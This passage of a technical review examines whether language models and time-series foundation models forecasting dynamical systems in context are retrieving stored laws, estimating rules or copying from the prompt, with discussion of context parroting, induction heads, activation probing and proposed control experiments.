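Plotting each trajectory separately would take almost no extra computation, since one pass through a series already gives an error at every length. But single curves are noisy. Psychologists deal with this by using backward learning curves, which align the learners at the moment of success before averaging. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times. The ordinary average rose gradually. When they aligned the learners at the start of each one's long run of at least 83% correct, the jump reappeared. In data from people learning to sort images by a rule, the same method showed accuracy rising from about 55% to 96% at that point.

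The alignment can create part of the jump, because a block of trials just before the successful run cannot have met the criterion. Smith and Ell ran further simulations and found that this effect hardly mattered for a jump as large as the one in their human data. It could matter more for trajectories, where a poor predictor sometimes comes close to the right value by luck.

Plotting the error on each Lorenz trajectory separately would show whether the mean falls smoothly only because of averaging. If each error dropped suddenly, at a different length each time, the mean could still decline smoothly, but its shape would not show how the model improves. Sudden drops would not prove retrieval, however. Smith and Ell attribute the jumps in their human data to people discovering the rule, and a model that found an equation from the data might improve just as suddenly.

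A single learning curve would only partly reveal whether a model was gradually coming to trust one law. A curve that started flat and then steepened on logarithmic axes would fit this gradual shift better than it would fit estimation, but the two could look the same over a short range. A sudden drop followed by a long, slow decline, similar to the late start and gradual improvement of Harris's rats, would suggest that the model had settled on the form of a law and was still fitting its constants. It would not show whether that form came from the model's weights or from the prompt.

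Plotting each trajectory's error curve separately would not reveal a dense library or a remembered law with fitted constants. In both cases, the error on every trajectory follows the estimation curve, so the individual curves have the same slope as the average. Detecting these forms of retrieval requires changing the systems, for example to ones governed by laws that could not have appeared in the model's training data.

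## Can copying from the prompt produce the same curve?

Copying needs no stored law and no estimate of any constant, yet its error also falls as the prompt gets longer. Zhang and Gilpin turned this strategy into an algorithm they call context parroting. On chaotic systems, its error follows a power law, as did the error of the language model in Liu and colleagues' study. Context parroting also forecasts these systems better than several large neural networks designed for forecasting.

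The algorithm has one setting, D, the number of latest readings it matches. It measures the distance between the last D readings and every earlier stretch of the same length, except those too close to the end of the prompt. Then it finds the closest match and outputs the values that followed it. If it reaches the end of the prompt before the forecast is long enough, it keeps repeating the copied values.

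In the earlier spring copying example, where 849, 818 matched 850, 807, D was 2. Copying three values from there gives 689, 525 and 354, while the true values are 708, 548 and 376.

Matching a single reading would work badly. The spring's string contains a 426 that precedes 599 and a 449 that precedes 289. The two readings are close, but the mass is moving up in one case and down in the other. The readings just before them, 271 and 621, show the direction. Matching several successive readings of one variable is a form of delay embedding, which treats those readings as the coordinates of a single point. By Takens's theorem, 2d + 1 readings are generally enough to tell apart all the states on an attractor of dimension d. A copier can therefore take account of variables that the prompt leaves out, such as two of the three in the Lorenz system, without knowing the equations.

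### Why a longer prompt gives a better copy

A copier improves because a longer prompt contains closer matches. The example spring returns close to the same point of its swing after 25 steps, closer after 88 and much closer after 377. Once the prompt is long enough to include each match, the copied value is off by at most about 23, 6 and 1.5 units respectively. The product of each error and its number of steps is between 540 and 590, so the error falls roughly as 1/L.

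An ideal estimator or an ideal retriever would reach its plateau on this spring within a few readings, while the copier keeps improving for hundreds of steps. A long, steady fall in error on a clean, simple system is therefore better evidence of copying than of inference.

For other systems, the rate depends on the shape of the attractor, which Zhang and Gilpin describe by its correlation dimension, d. To measure d, we count the pairs of points on the attractor that lie within a distance ε of each other. This count grows in proportion to ε^d. If the points cover a surface evenly, doubling ε quadruples the count, so d is 2. Chaotic attractors usually have fractional dimensions. For the Lorenz attractor, d is about 2.05.

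Suppose that the attractor has size R. A randomly chosen earlier state lies within ε of the current one with a probability of about (ε/R)^d, so a prompt with L states contains about L(ε/R)^d states that close. The nearest one lies roughly where this number equals 1, at a distance of

ε ≈ R × L^(−1/d)

Over one step, the copied path and the true path move apart by a factor that doesn't depend on L, on average. The one-step error is therefore proportional to the distance of the match, and the scaling exponent is 1/d. For an attractor 700 units across, the formula gives these distances to the nearest match:

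| Correlation dimension | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 70 | 22 | 7 |
| 3 | 151 | 70 | 32 |

Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as much context on a two-dimensional attractor and a thousand times as much on a three-dimensional one.

The derivation treats the earlier states as random draws from the attractor. But successive readings of a slow system lie close together, so a run of them may provide only one useful match. The formula should hold only after the trajectory has returned to the same neighbourhood many times.

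Zhang and Gilpin tested the prediction on 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. They took 30 readings per Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. With D = 10, the one-step error and the distance to the best match both fell as power laws with the same exponent. The fitted exponents had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d.

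A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it shows that systems with lower dimensions have steeper curves, but not that the exponent equals 1/d. The curves also come from the copying algorithm, not a language model. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that the same geometry partly explains the power laws that Liu and colleagues found. This is plausible, but they would need to compare the exponents system by system to show it.

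### Copying circuits in language models

Language models have components called induction heads that copy from the prompt. According to Olsson and colleagues, an induction head is the second of two attention heads (the transformer components that carry out attention) that work together in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then attends to positions where the recorded token matches the current token, and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions.

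Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice. Nothing in the weights could help predict a random sequence, so a model that predicts the repetition must be using the prompt. The rule also works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training.

Exact matching isn't enough for a trajectory, because close values such as 818 and 807 don't match. Olsson and colleagues propose that some heads perform a "fuzzy" version, which matches similar tokens and predicts a similar continuation. Their evidence that induction heads matter is causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. Zhang and Gilpin add that several induction heads together could match a run of tokens and so carry out context parroting. They offer this as a natural parallel and don't demonstrate such a circuit.

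Later experiments suggest that induction heads don't explain all in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact.

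The fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) disabled each type of head in models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the damage at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Further into the text, the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing, while the damage from disabling function-vector heads largely levelled off. In the model with the standard design, function-vector heads still mattered more overall.

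This resembles the contrast in the original argument, except that copying takes the place of inference. The contribution of the heads that represent the task soon stops growing, as expected of task identification, while the contribution of the heads that match and repeat earlier text keeps growing. However, the prompts were ordinary text, and induction heads may do something more abstract than copying when the prompt is a trajectory.

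### Copying against trained forecasters

The best evidence of copying on trajectories comes from time-series foundation models, which are networks trained on many series that can forecast new ones without further training. Chronos, for example, has the architecture of a language model, but its tokens stand for ranges of values. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) found that Chronos's forecasts were closely related to how well the latest readings matched earlier stretches of the prompt. The relation was stronger than for NBEATS, a network that must be trained on the system it forecasts.

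Copying from the prompt can lead to wrong predictions. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) gave Chronos a sine wave, which it continued easily by copying. Then they gave it a wave whose swings first grew and later shrank. The last swings resembled the small ones at the beginning, so Chronos predicted that they would grow again. A related model, Chronos-Bolt, relied mainly on recent readings and did much better. When the swings shrank from the start, Chronos had no misleading match to copy and followed the decline to some extent. So Chronos can do more than copy, but a good match earlier in the prompt may mislead it.

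Zhang and Gilpin gave several such models 512 readings from each of the 135 chaotic systems in their benchmark and asked for the next 300. Parroting stayed close to the true trajectory for 2.15 Lyapunov times on average, compared with 1.68 for Chronos and 1.07 for TimesFM, another foundation model. With 50 readings per Lyapunov time instead of 30, parroting stayed close for only 1.41 Lyapunov times, because the same number of readings covers a shorter piece of the trajectory and includes fewer returns near earlier states.

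They also used a simulated turbulent flow, simulated coupled oscillators, heart recordings and measurements from electronic circuits. The table gives the average absolute error over 50 steps for parroting and three of the foundation models.

| Data | Parroting | Chronos | Time-MoE | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.394 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.684 |
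| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.004 |

Time-MoE and Moirai did slightly better on turbulence, but the differences are small compared with the variation between trials. Parroting needed about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

Chronos beat parroting when the prompt was short, probably because it can continue a local trend before the trajectory has returned to any earlier point. With longer prompts, parroting overtook Chronos and kept improving, while Chronos stopped improving at 512 readings, the most it can use. Its designers set that limit before training, so the plateau has nothing to do with retrieval.

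Zhang and Gilpin say that a model that can't beat parroting, or copying from the prompt, has "arguably" failed to learn the physics of the system. This standard is reasonable when copying works poorly, as it does with short prompts or high-dimensional attractors. It is too strict for a long, clean record of a simple system, where copying is so accurate that a model with the right equation could still lose because its estimates of the constants were slightly off. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model has learned the physics, since Chronos passes it at short contexts, apparently by continuing trends.

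Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, show how little a forecaster needs to improve on plain copying. They took DynaMix, a foundation model for dynamical systems, and simplified it until only two adjustable numbers remained. A further condition, that the formula must reproduce the prompt exactly, leaves one number, α:

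next value = value after the match + α × (current value − matched value)

With α = 0, the formula is the same as parroting. With α = 1, it copies the change that followed the match instead of the value that followed it. For the spring after 27 readings, the current value is 818, the match is 807, and the value after the match is 689. Parroting predicts 689, while the formula with α = 1 predicts 689 + (818 − 807) = 700, which is closer to the true value of 708. The formula also searches for a new match at every step of the forecast.

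Hemmer and colleagues prove that parroting always ends in a loop, so it can't produce real chaos. Zhang and Gilpin agree that it only produces loops, but point out that a long prompt allows very long loops, which reproduce many statistics of a chaotic system. The two groups disagree partly because they care about different measures. When Hemmer and colleagues fitted α to 54 chaotic systems by minimising the one-step error, they mostly got values below 1, which is the copying range. When they fitted it to the long-run shape of the attractor, the median α was about 1.01, and the formula behaved chaotically. After this second fit, the rate at which nearby trajectories separated had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true rate, compared with 0.18 after the one-step fit.

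In-context learning curves usually plot the one-step error. A model can keep this error low by predicting values close to those already in the prompt, even if it would get the long-run behaviour wrong.

A model that doesn't copy can still identify the dynamics poorly. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested Chronos-2, a newer version that accepts longer prompts, on systems under an outside force. The model's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.78 with the truth and only 0.16 with the continuation of the nearest match, so it was not copying. Won then changed the future force and compared the predicted effect of the change with the true effect. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no effect.

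For a single oscillator, Chronos-2's error fell from 0.94 with 128 readings to 0.57 with 8,192. A classical method that predicts each position from a weighted sum of past positions and forces reached an error of 0.02 with 256 readings. Chronos-2 typically predicted effects in the right direction but too small, and more context did not fix this. Its curve fell without parroting, but it still predicted the wrong response to a push. Won reduced the error at 1,024 readings from 0.67 to 0.17 by training the model for another 26 minutes on simulated forced systems, so the model had mostly lacked suitable training.

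### Copying one match or counting them all

Zhang and Gilpin's derivation covers deterministic systems. They expect it to hold for weakly random systems too, but leave strongly random ones, such as the Markov chains Liu and colleagues used, to future research.

Literal copying would produce a flat learning curve on those chains. Suppose that state A leads to four states with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A copier finds an earlier A and repeats whatever followed it, which is right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Always predicting the most likely state would be right 40% of the time. More context gives the copier more As to choose from, but none is a better match than the others, so its accuracy stays at 30%. LLaMA-2's error on such chains fell with more context, so it was not just repeating a single match.

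A predictor can do better by pooling the matches, as counting transitions does. Zhang and Gilpin show in an appendix that parroting is one extreme of a family of such methods. Each method averages over what followed earlier stretches, giving more weight to those that resemble the latest one. Parroting gives all the weight to the closest stretch, while counting weights all exact matches equally. A simplified form of attention computes the same kind of weighted average, so a transformer could plausibly do either.

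The appendix also argues that forecasts of random systems approach the best possible accuracy exponentially fast as the context length L grows, if correlations fade exponentially. This can be right only for a predictor that already has the correct probabilities and uses the prompt to find the current state. A predictor that has to estimate the probabilities by counting transitions still benefits from old data, and its excess log loss falls only as 1/L.

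### Transfer operators

Bao, Lai and Gilpin trained small transformers on one physical system, tested them on another, and argue that they count in this way. Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head in each layer, and received up to 512 readings at a time, sorted into 100 bins.

The networks appeared to use delay embedding. Bao, Lai and Gilpin gave them one variable from versions of Lorenz-96, a simplified weather model that can have anywhere from a few to dozens of variables. They worked out how many recent readings a Markov chain would need to best imitate each network's predictions. That number grew in proportion to the dimension of the full attractor, even though the prompt contained only one variable. The networks therefore adjusted to the complexity of the system in the prompt.

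They also compared the networks' predictions with the system's transfer operator, which describes how the probabilities of the system's possible states change over time. To approximate it, we can divide the attractor into regions and list, for each region, the probabilities of where the system will be one step later. Given the probability that the system is in each region now, we can use this table to estimate those probabilities after any number of steps.

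For example, a particle might move between two valleys, with a 98% chance of staying in its current valley at each step. The table then lists 98% for staying in each valley and 2% for leaving it. Information about the starting valley shrinks by a factor of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per step, so half of it is gone after about 17 steps. Such factors are called eigenvalues, and the ones closest to 1 correspond to the slowest changes, such as the crossings between the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor.

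Bao, Lai and Gilpin built one table from the complete trajectories, including variables the network had not seen, and another from the network's predictions after each short run of readings. The tables' largest eigenvalues matched closely, as did the regions where the system tends to linger. This goes beyond parroting, because a table combines evidence from every visit to a region. If A led to B early in the prompt and B led to C much later, the table implies that A can lead to C in two steps, even if A, B and C never occurred consecutively.

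But the networks did not rely on counting alone. Their loss on a new system tended to be larger the more that system differed from the training system (Spearman correlation 0.72). A network that used only counts from the prompt would do equally well whatever it had trained on. When Bao, Lai and Gilpin trained more networks with longer windows, the loss on new systems also levelled off early. They suggest that counting short runs of readings doesn't require a long training window.

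Their 1/L law describes a measure that grows with the square of the errors in the probabilities, so the errors themselves fall only as 1/√L. On a two-dimensional attractor, the error from copying also falls as 1/√L, as does the error in constants that a predictor estimates from noisy readings. The Lorenz attractor, one of the best-known test systems, is very nearly two-dimensional, so it is one of the systems where the slope is least useful for distinguishing copying, counting and estimation.

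### Is counting physical inference?

The transition probabilities of a Markov chain are the rule that generates its data. A model that estimates them by counting has inferred the whole rule, so the falling error on random chains is evidence of inference.

For a spring or the Lorenz system, the table records what the rule does in the regions that the trajectory has visited. A long chaotic trajectory visits almost every part of its attractor, so a fine enough table would give good short-term forecasts and the right long-run statistics. Scientists who want only such forecasts and statistics might not need an equation.

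Counting predicts worse than physical inference when the table has no matching entries. If someone pulls the example spring back half as far, its first readings are 675 and 654. The closest match in the first 28 readings of the original swing is 764, 621, followed by 449, so counting predicts 449. The true next value is 595, which anyone who had worked out c could calculate. A longer record of the original swing would not help much, because the spring never moved this way during that swing.

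A transformer that counts transitions in the prompt could be using the counts to estimate a new rule or to identify one it stored during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* compares transformers trained on Markov chains with two predictors that both count how often each state follows each other state. One estimates the transition probabilities directly from the counts. The other uses the counts to identify which training chain produced the prompt, then predicts with that chain's stored probabilities.

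## Do measurements inside the model support the inference reading?

Retrieval, copying and estimation can all produce the same learning curve, so some researchers have looked at what changes inside the model as the context grows. If the model is working out the physics, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt) might come to reflect quantities such as energy. The main study of this kind is *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025), the revised and retitled version of the paper on coupled springs from the first section.

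### Forecasting the third mass

Song and colleagues simulated three masses on a line, joined by two springs, and recorded their positions every 0.1 units of time. They gave Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, a short written description of the system and a history of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 time steps. The model had to forecast the next 32 steps, but at each step the prompt supplied the true positions of the first two masses, and the model generated only the position of the third. This simplified the task and gave the researchers a fixed place in the text to read the activations.

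The two supplied positions make the task much easier. No outside force acts on the masses, so their total momentum is constant and their centre of mass moves at a constant speed:

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ = a + bt

The third position is therefore a weighted sum of the other two positions, the time, and a constant. In exact arithmetic, four earlier time steps generally determine the four weights. Someone who knew the weights could calculate the third position at every later step from the other two and the time, without knowing anything about springs.

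Song and colleagues measure two errors, because a forecast that settles on the average position of an oscillating mass can have a moderate position error without oscillating at all. The second error compares velocities, meaning the changes from one step to the next. They divide each root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the true values and combine the results as

r = √(E_x² + E_Δx²)

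A forecast that always predicts the average has position and velocity errors of about 1, so its r is about 1.4. The velocity error is very sensitive to jitter. If a mass swings with a frequency of 1, its position typically changes by 0.1 standard deviations per step. Random errors of 0.05 standard deviations in the predicted positions then give a position error of 0.05 but a velocity error of about 0.7.

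Both errors fell as the history grew. Forecasts from short histories often captured only a rough oscillation, while those from long histories followed the oscillation's timing and height more closely. The five history lengths span only a factor of 16, too little to establish the exact shape of the curve.

### Energy in the activations

A transformer has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. In Qwen3-14B the list has 5,120 numbers. Song and colleagues recorded them at every fourth layer and at the last layer, just before the model generated the third position. They calculated how strongly each number correlated with the system's total energy, and with other quantities such as kinetic energy, potential energy, position and velocity.

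Song and colleagues plot the 30 strongest correlations in each layer. The correlations with energy-related quantities were fairly weak in the early layers, grew towards the middle ones and then levelled off or declined slightly. They also strengthened gradually as the histories got longer and the forecasts improved. Song and colleagues conclude that the model spontaneously forms representations of physical concepts, and they report that the energy signal persists across model sizes and systems of different complexity.

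Song and colleagues sampled 500 trajectories but analysed the activations for only 20 successful forecasts and 20 failed ones. Total energy doesn't change during a frictionless run, so the 20 successful runs contain 640 forecast steps but only 20 different energies. Among 5,120 activations, some will match 20 values by chance. If the activations were constant within each run and unrelated to energy, the 30 strongest correlations would still be between about 0.6 and 0.75.

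The baseline is the correlation between the activations and a random number on the same scale as the energy. This is a fair comparison only if the random number stays fixed within each run, as the energy does. If it were redrawn at every step, there would be 640 independent values, and the highest correlation by chance would be only about 0.15. Any activation that merely differed from run to run could then seem to encode energy.

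A similar objection applies to the growth with context length. With a longer history, the activations may depend more on the particular trajectory and would then correlate better with any fixed property of it. The objection applies less to kinetic and potential energy because they vary within a run, although they are closely tied to the speeds and positions of the masses.

The positions in the prompt don't even determine the energy. Doubling every mass and every stiffness would double the energy without changing the motion. The simulations in the first version of the paper used random masses and stiffnesses, so no model could have calculated the energy from the positions. An activation that correlates with energy in those simulations must reflect some other quantity that correlates with energy, such as how fast the masses swing.

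The failed runs are also an imperfect control group, because in most of them the forecast collapsed to a constant. Their activations may differ from those of successful runs because the model is repeating a number, whether or not it represents energy.

Another complication is that the revision gives the model a description of the system. In the first version, the model saw only raw numbers, without instructions, which Song and colleagues listed as a limitation. The description's wording is the same in every run, so it can't create a correlation with energy by itself. But it could prompt the model to compute something it learned in training to associate with springs, and the energy signal would then partly result from retrieval.

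### From removing features to measuring gradients

The first version looked for energy with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. Song and colleagues used 10,240 features and studied coupled pendulums as well as springs. For the pendulums, the features that followed total energy were no more closely related to kinetic energy than to a random baseline when histories were short, but the relationship became much stronger with longer histories.

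They also removed the features that correlated most with energy. This increased the model's errors when it forecast 16 steps after histories of 256, 512 and 1,024 steps. For the pendulums, the increase was greater with longer histories. They concluded that the features were necessary for successful forecasting. But they describe no comparison with removing features unrelated to energy, and removing almost any strong feature might disturb a forecast that has to be right to three digits.

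The revision mainly uses the raw activations, on the grounds that an autoencoder can rarely reproduce them perfectly and even small discrepancies can change the digits a model outputs. The same problem may have contributed to the damage in the earlier intervention.

The revision replaces feature removal with gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an activation shifts slightly. Song and colleagues use them to estimate how much each activation contributes to the predicted digits. Activations that correlated more strongly with energy also contributed more. The researchers did not find this pattern for position, and they take the difference as a sign that the energy signal is more than numbers copied from the input.

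That conclusion seems too strong. A transformer can use attention to fetch the last position from earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to hold the position in the activations just before its answer. We therefore can't judge how much the forecast depends on position from weak attribution at that one place. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes, so they don't show that raising the supposed energy signal would make the model forecast a more energetic motion.

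Testing that would require steering, which means deliberately shifting activations and observing the effect on the output. Song and colleagues did not try it. They cite work by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues on models trained on video, in which changing the represented direction of motion took a joint shift along dozens of dimensions. This is a good reason to expect that steering a single activation would fail, and not to put much weight on single activations that correlate with energy.

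### When an encoded quantity is a by-product

A quantity can become easier to read from a network's activations as the network's predictions improve, even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained small transformers on oscillators, count such parallel improvement as only correlational evidence. They first trained 25 networks on a simpler task, predicting the next y from a prompt of number pairs related by y = wx. In the most accurate networks, w became easier to read from the activations as the context grew, closely tracking the improvement in the predictions.

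They then altered the activations so that every network should behave as if w were 0.5. This worked in four networks, worked partly in five and failed in 16. A failure doesn't prove that a network ignores w, because the change may have missed the form in which the network uses it. But a network can also do without w. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, it could calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply the result by y₁.

For the oscillators, Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods for advancing position and velocity by one step. They could read quantities from all three methods in the activations, and networks that encoded these quantities better generally predicted better. But when they replaced activations with ones reconstructed from each method's quantities, the matrix exponential did far better than the other two. This method multiplies the current position and velocity by a two-by-two matrix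 and is exact for any step length. They suspect that the networks use only this method and that the other quantities are by-products of it. The evidence was much weaker for oscillators with friction.

A task with words shows how a by-product in a model's activations can look like something the model has discovered. Park and colleagues gave language models random walks on a four-by-four grid of words, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. As the walk got longer, the models predicted valid next words more often, and the average activations for the 16 words formed a grid. Park and colleagues attributed the better predictions to this reorganisation.

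*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) offers a simpler explanation. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy reached about 90% after roughly a thousand words. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads, which copy from the prompt, cut accuracy to about 40% but left the grid in place. With 32 random heads disabled, accuracy was about 85%. So good predictions required the induction heads, and the grid alone was not enough.

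The post traces the grid to the heads that pass on information about the previous word. Since that word is always a neighbour, each word's average activation becomes a mixture of its own activation and its neighbours'. One round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid. But this account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, since those heads are active from the start.

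Interventions on walks of this kind suggest that the structure may have some effect on predictions after all. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) compared walks on grids with walks on rings. It averaged the difference in activations over 1,000 walks of each kind and added the result to the activations for new prompts. The predictions moved towards the other type of graph, but they did not when the added vector was a random one of the same length or was computed from shuffled labels. Replacing a prompt's activations in a late layer with those from the other type of walk almost completely changed the model's preference between the two graph types. These results fit a model that both copies from the prompt and represents the graph's structure.

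Even so, models may be unable to use such a representation for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models with public weights mostly fail to use structures of this kind when a new task requires them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples can get models to use them. An energy signal might likewise be present in the activations without helping the model forecast the springs.

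### Why eight readings should be enough, and aren't

An efficient predictor would need very little history for this system if the readings were exact. As long as the masses keep their order along the line, the equations of motion are linear, and each position is a steady drift plus two oscillations with fixed frequencies. The second differences

d(t) = x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)

remove the drift. They obey a longer version of the rule for the single spring:

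d(t+2) = p [d(t+1) + d(t−1)] − q d(t) − d(t−2)

Here p and q depend only on the two frequencies and the time step. Finding these two unknowns takes two such equations, which together involve six successive differences and therefore eight successive positions. Eight exact readings of one mass generally determine its entire future, even without the positions of the other two masses.

Eight readings are far too few if they are rounded. For example, if every mass and stiffness equals 1, the frequencies are 1 and √3, which makes p about 3.960 and q about 5.920. For very slow oscillations, p and q would approach 4 and 6, so only their small departures from those values carry information about the frequencies. If the slower oscillation in this example spans 700 units of the last digit, its second differences are at most 3.5 units, and rounding typically changes each of them by 0.7.

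Statisticians call such a problem poorly conditioned because small errors in the readings become large errors in the constants. A longer record helps. In this example, 32 steps cover only half a cycle of the slower oscillation, while 512 cover about eight cycles. Even a predictor that made excellent use of its data might therefore improve between 32 and 512 steps.

A model that used its data badly would also improve with a longer history, and so would a model that copied, because eight cycles provide much better matches than half a cycle. Song and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they varied the length of the history but kept the precision and spacing of the readings fixed. They also report no results for a fitted linear rule or a copying algorithm on the same histories, so we can't tell how much of the improvement reflects the limits of the data and how much reflects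 the model's slowness in using them.

### Following the predictions instead

Researchers can also track the full probability distribution a model assigns to the next value, which contains much more information than a single error. In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) did this for a task without dynamics. They gave LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral models up to 200 numbers, drawn independently from a fixed distribution and written with two digits, so the only thing to learn was the distribution's shape.

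At each context length, a model's prediction is a list of 100 probabilities, one for each two-digit number. As the context grows, these lists form a path from a nearly uniform distribution towards the true one. To draw the path, Liu and colleagues measured the Hellinger distance between every pair of distributions:

D² = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

They then placed the distributions on a flat map that preserved these distances as well as possible. In the main experiments, two dimensions captured about 90% of the variation. Two methods with the same error at a given context length can occupy different places on the map, so the path can distinguish methods that an ordinary learning curve cannot.

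The map also includes two standard methods for comparison. A histogram that starts with one imaginary observation of every number took the most direct route to the true distribution, but moved slowly. Kernel density estimation, which places a bump around each observed value, stayed close to the family of bell curves. The language models all took similar routes between these two.

Liu and colleagues imitated LLaMA-2's path closely, though not exactly, with a kernel method whose bumps had an adjustable width and shape. In standard theory, the width of the bumps is proportional to n^(−1/5), where n is the number of observations, so ten times the data narrows them by only 37%. LLaMA-2's fitted bumps narrowed much faster. Liu and colleagues describe the imitation as having just two parameters, but they refitted both at every context length, so it compactly describes what the model did but wouldn't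 predict what it would do with more data. The fit is still informative, because the same procedure failed to imitate the histogram.

A kernel method provides little information about values far from any it has seen. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models might implement something like it with "dispersive" induction heads, which would raise the probability of both earlier values and values similar to them. They measured only the models' outputs, so they have not shown that such heads exist. The training data could also explain the routes near the bell curves. Liu and colleagues think that bell curves are probably very common in that data, and a model that began with a familiar shape and then adjusted it to the prompt might take a similar route.

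They stopped at 200 numbers because LLaMA-2's accuracy usually stopped improving around there. This is consistent with the trajectory experiments, in which its error kept falling for up to 1,000 steps, because predicting a trajectory requires a separate distribution for each current state. If a system had ten distinguishable states and visited them equally often, it would take 2,000 steps to provide 200 examples of what follows each one. A model could therefore stop learning about each state after about 200 examples and still produce a curve that falls throughout the experiment.

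## Which controls would make the curve diagnostic?

A single curve cannot distinguish retrieval, fitting, estimation and copying, but each should respond differently when an experimenter changes the system, the prompt or the test. The table gives the expected response to eight such changes for a model that relies on only one of these processes. A "high plateau" is one well above the error floor.

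| Control | Retrieval of a law | Retrieved law plus fitting | Estimation from data alone | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming or misnaming the system | Right name: earlier plateau. Wrong name: high plateau | Right name lowers the early error, wrong name raises it | No change | No change |
| Unusual instead of textbook parameters | High plateau | No change | No change | No change |
| Altered law | High plateau | High plateau, unless the stored form can fit the new law | No change | No change, if the path repeats itself as often |
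| Random system of matched complexity | No useful prediction | No useful prediction | Same curve as for the physical system | Same curve as for the physical system |
| Change of law in mid-trajectory | Jump, then a quick drop if the new law is stored | Jump, then a decline as the model refits the constants | Jump, then a slow decline as new data outweigh old | Rising error until the new path repeats itself |
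| Test states outside the visited region | Accurate | Accurate once the model knows the constants | Accurate only if the rule extends beyond the data | Inaccurate |
| Curves for single trajectories | One sudden drop | Sudden drop, then a gradual decline | Gradual decline | Error follows the distance to the closest match |
| Comparison with copying, persistence and an ideal learner | Beats an ideal learner that starts without the law | Close to an ideal learner that knows the form of the law | Close to an ideal learner that does not know the form | Same errors as the copying algorithm |

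### Changing what the model can recall

The easiest control is to give the model the same numbers under different descriptions. One prompt could correctly label them as the positions of three coupled masses, another could label them as daily temperatures, and a third could leave them unlabeled. A name can help only through stored knowledge, so a difference between the curves is evidence of retrieval. If the model recalls the form of the law and fits the constants, the difference should be largest at short contexts and shrink as the model gets more data. The prompts need to give the same information about the format, because otherwise the model may improve just by learning how to answer. Song and colleagues described the system correctly in every run of their revised study, which provides one arm of this comparison.

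In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) disguised a quantity instead of a system. They gave three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun. For ten of the positions, they also gave the strength of the gravitational force, labeled only as the "outcome". The models had to fill in the other 440 outcomes, and most of their answers were poor.

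Newton's law makes this task easy. In the example prompt, the outcome multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is 0.0212 at both of the first two labelled positions. The squared distance at the last position is about 656, so the outcome should be 0.0212/656, or about 0.0000323. All three models surely had the inverse-square law in their weights, but they mostly failed to recognise that it applied. Poor performance on a disguised system therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant law.

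To test whether the model stored the constants too, an experimenter could change those of the Lorenz system from 10, 28 and 8/3 to 10.7, 29.3 and 2.5, which should also produce chaos and a very similar attractor. A model that had memorised the textbook system would do worse on the second version. A model that copied, fitted the constants or estimated the rule from data should do about equally well on both. This control can therefore detect complete retrieval, but it can't distinguish between the other three processes.

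A model can't have stored the law of a randomly generated system. The random Markov chains are an existing control of this kind, but they differ from the Lorenz system in so many ways that the learning curves are hard to compare. A closer match would be a set of three equations with randomly drawn quadratic terms, keeping only the draws that produce chaos with about the same correlation dimension as the Lorenz attractor. If a model's error were clearly lower on the Lorenz system than on these random systems, the difference would measure how much its memory of the Lorenz equations helped. Memory would have contributed nothing measurable if the curves coincided. Bao, Lai and Gilpin had an easier version of this problem, because they trained their own networks and knew which system each one had seen.

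### Making the remembered law wrong

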